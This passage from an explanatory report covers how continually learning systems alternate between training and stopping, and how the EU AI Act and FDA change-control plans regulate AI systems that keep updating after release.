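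Systems that act on people already commonly alternate between learning and stopping. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle in which a system learns during a deployment, then researchers analyse the data and revise the algorithm for the next deployment. One example is a phone app that decides when to send health prompts. Exploration is risky there because users who get badly timed prompts may delete the app. The two phases can overlap, with researchers analysing one batch of data while the system collects the next.

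Behdin and colleagues object to people deciding when a policy should learn, and an automatic trigger partly answers that objection. Whether stopping does more good than harm also depends on how often the environment changes. If a correction takes 1,200 updates and the environment changes again within 1,000, the policy would never reach the stopping test, so it is better to keep a constant step size and test the old skills regularly. If the environment changes only once in 100,000 updates, a policy that stops between changes avoids nearly all of the extra noise and interference from continued training.

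### What regulators ask of systems that keep learning

The European Union's AI Act has a rule for high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. High-risk is a legal category that includes many uses in areas such as employment. *Article 15*, in the European Commission's copy, requires developers to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence the input for future operations. The Act calls this effect a feedback loop and requires suitable measures against it. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, and the later copy on artificialintelligenceact.eu has the same wording.

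An on-policy learner cannot eliminate such a loop, because it trains on the results of its own actions. Its developers can only reduce the risk. The obvious options are evenly spaced outside data and tests on independent data. The Act does not prescribe a step size, a stopping rule or a number of trials.

A high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment, and a "substantial modification" requires a new one. According to myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4*, changes from continued learning do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and documented them at the first assessment. The European Commission's *Recital 128* adds that the assessment must have covered them. This suits planned adaptation better than correcting an unexpected fault, because a provider can describe the update method, its limits and its tests beforehand, but not a wrong goal that nobody has noticed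 yet. Article 43.4 does not specify how detailed the description must be.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical devices submit a predetermined change control plan. Once the FDA authorizes the plan, the maker can carry out the listed changes without a new application for each. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), the current version for AI devices, recommends that a plan describe the changes, the methods for developing and checking them, and their likely impact. The recommendations are not binding, but Congress provided for the plans themselves in a 2022 law.

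The longer text that the FDA issued in December 2024 explicitly includes devices that update themselves automatically. Its advice resembles the procedure above in several ways:

- Makers should set boundaries on the range of automatic updates and state how often updates will come.
- Test data should be independent of the training data and should generally come from several other sites.
- Each new version should face comparison with the original device and with the previous version.
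- The plan should name the triggers for retraining, such as a certain quantity of new data or an observed drift.
- If a change misses its acceptance criteria and the maker cannot resolve the failure, the maker should record it and not release the change.

Most makers of AI devices were not using predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) between 2023 and 2025, according to research by Dabek and colleagues described in RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) reports about 1,450 authorized AI devices and describes an unsettled debate over whether the FDA needs new powers to monitor them after release. Congress has asked the agency to report on that question.
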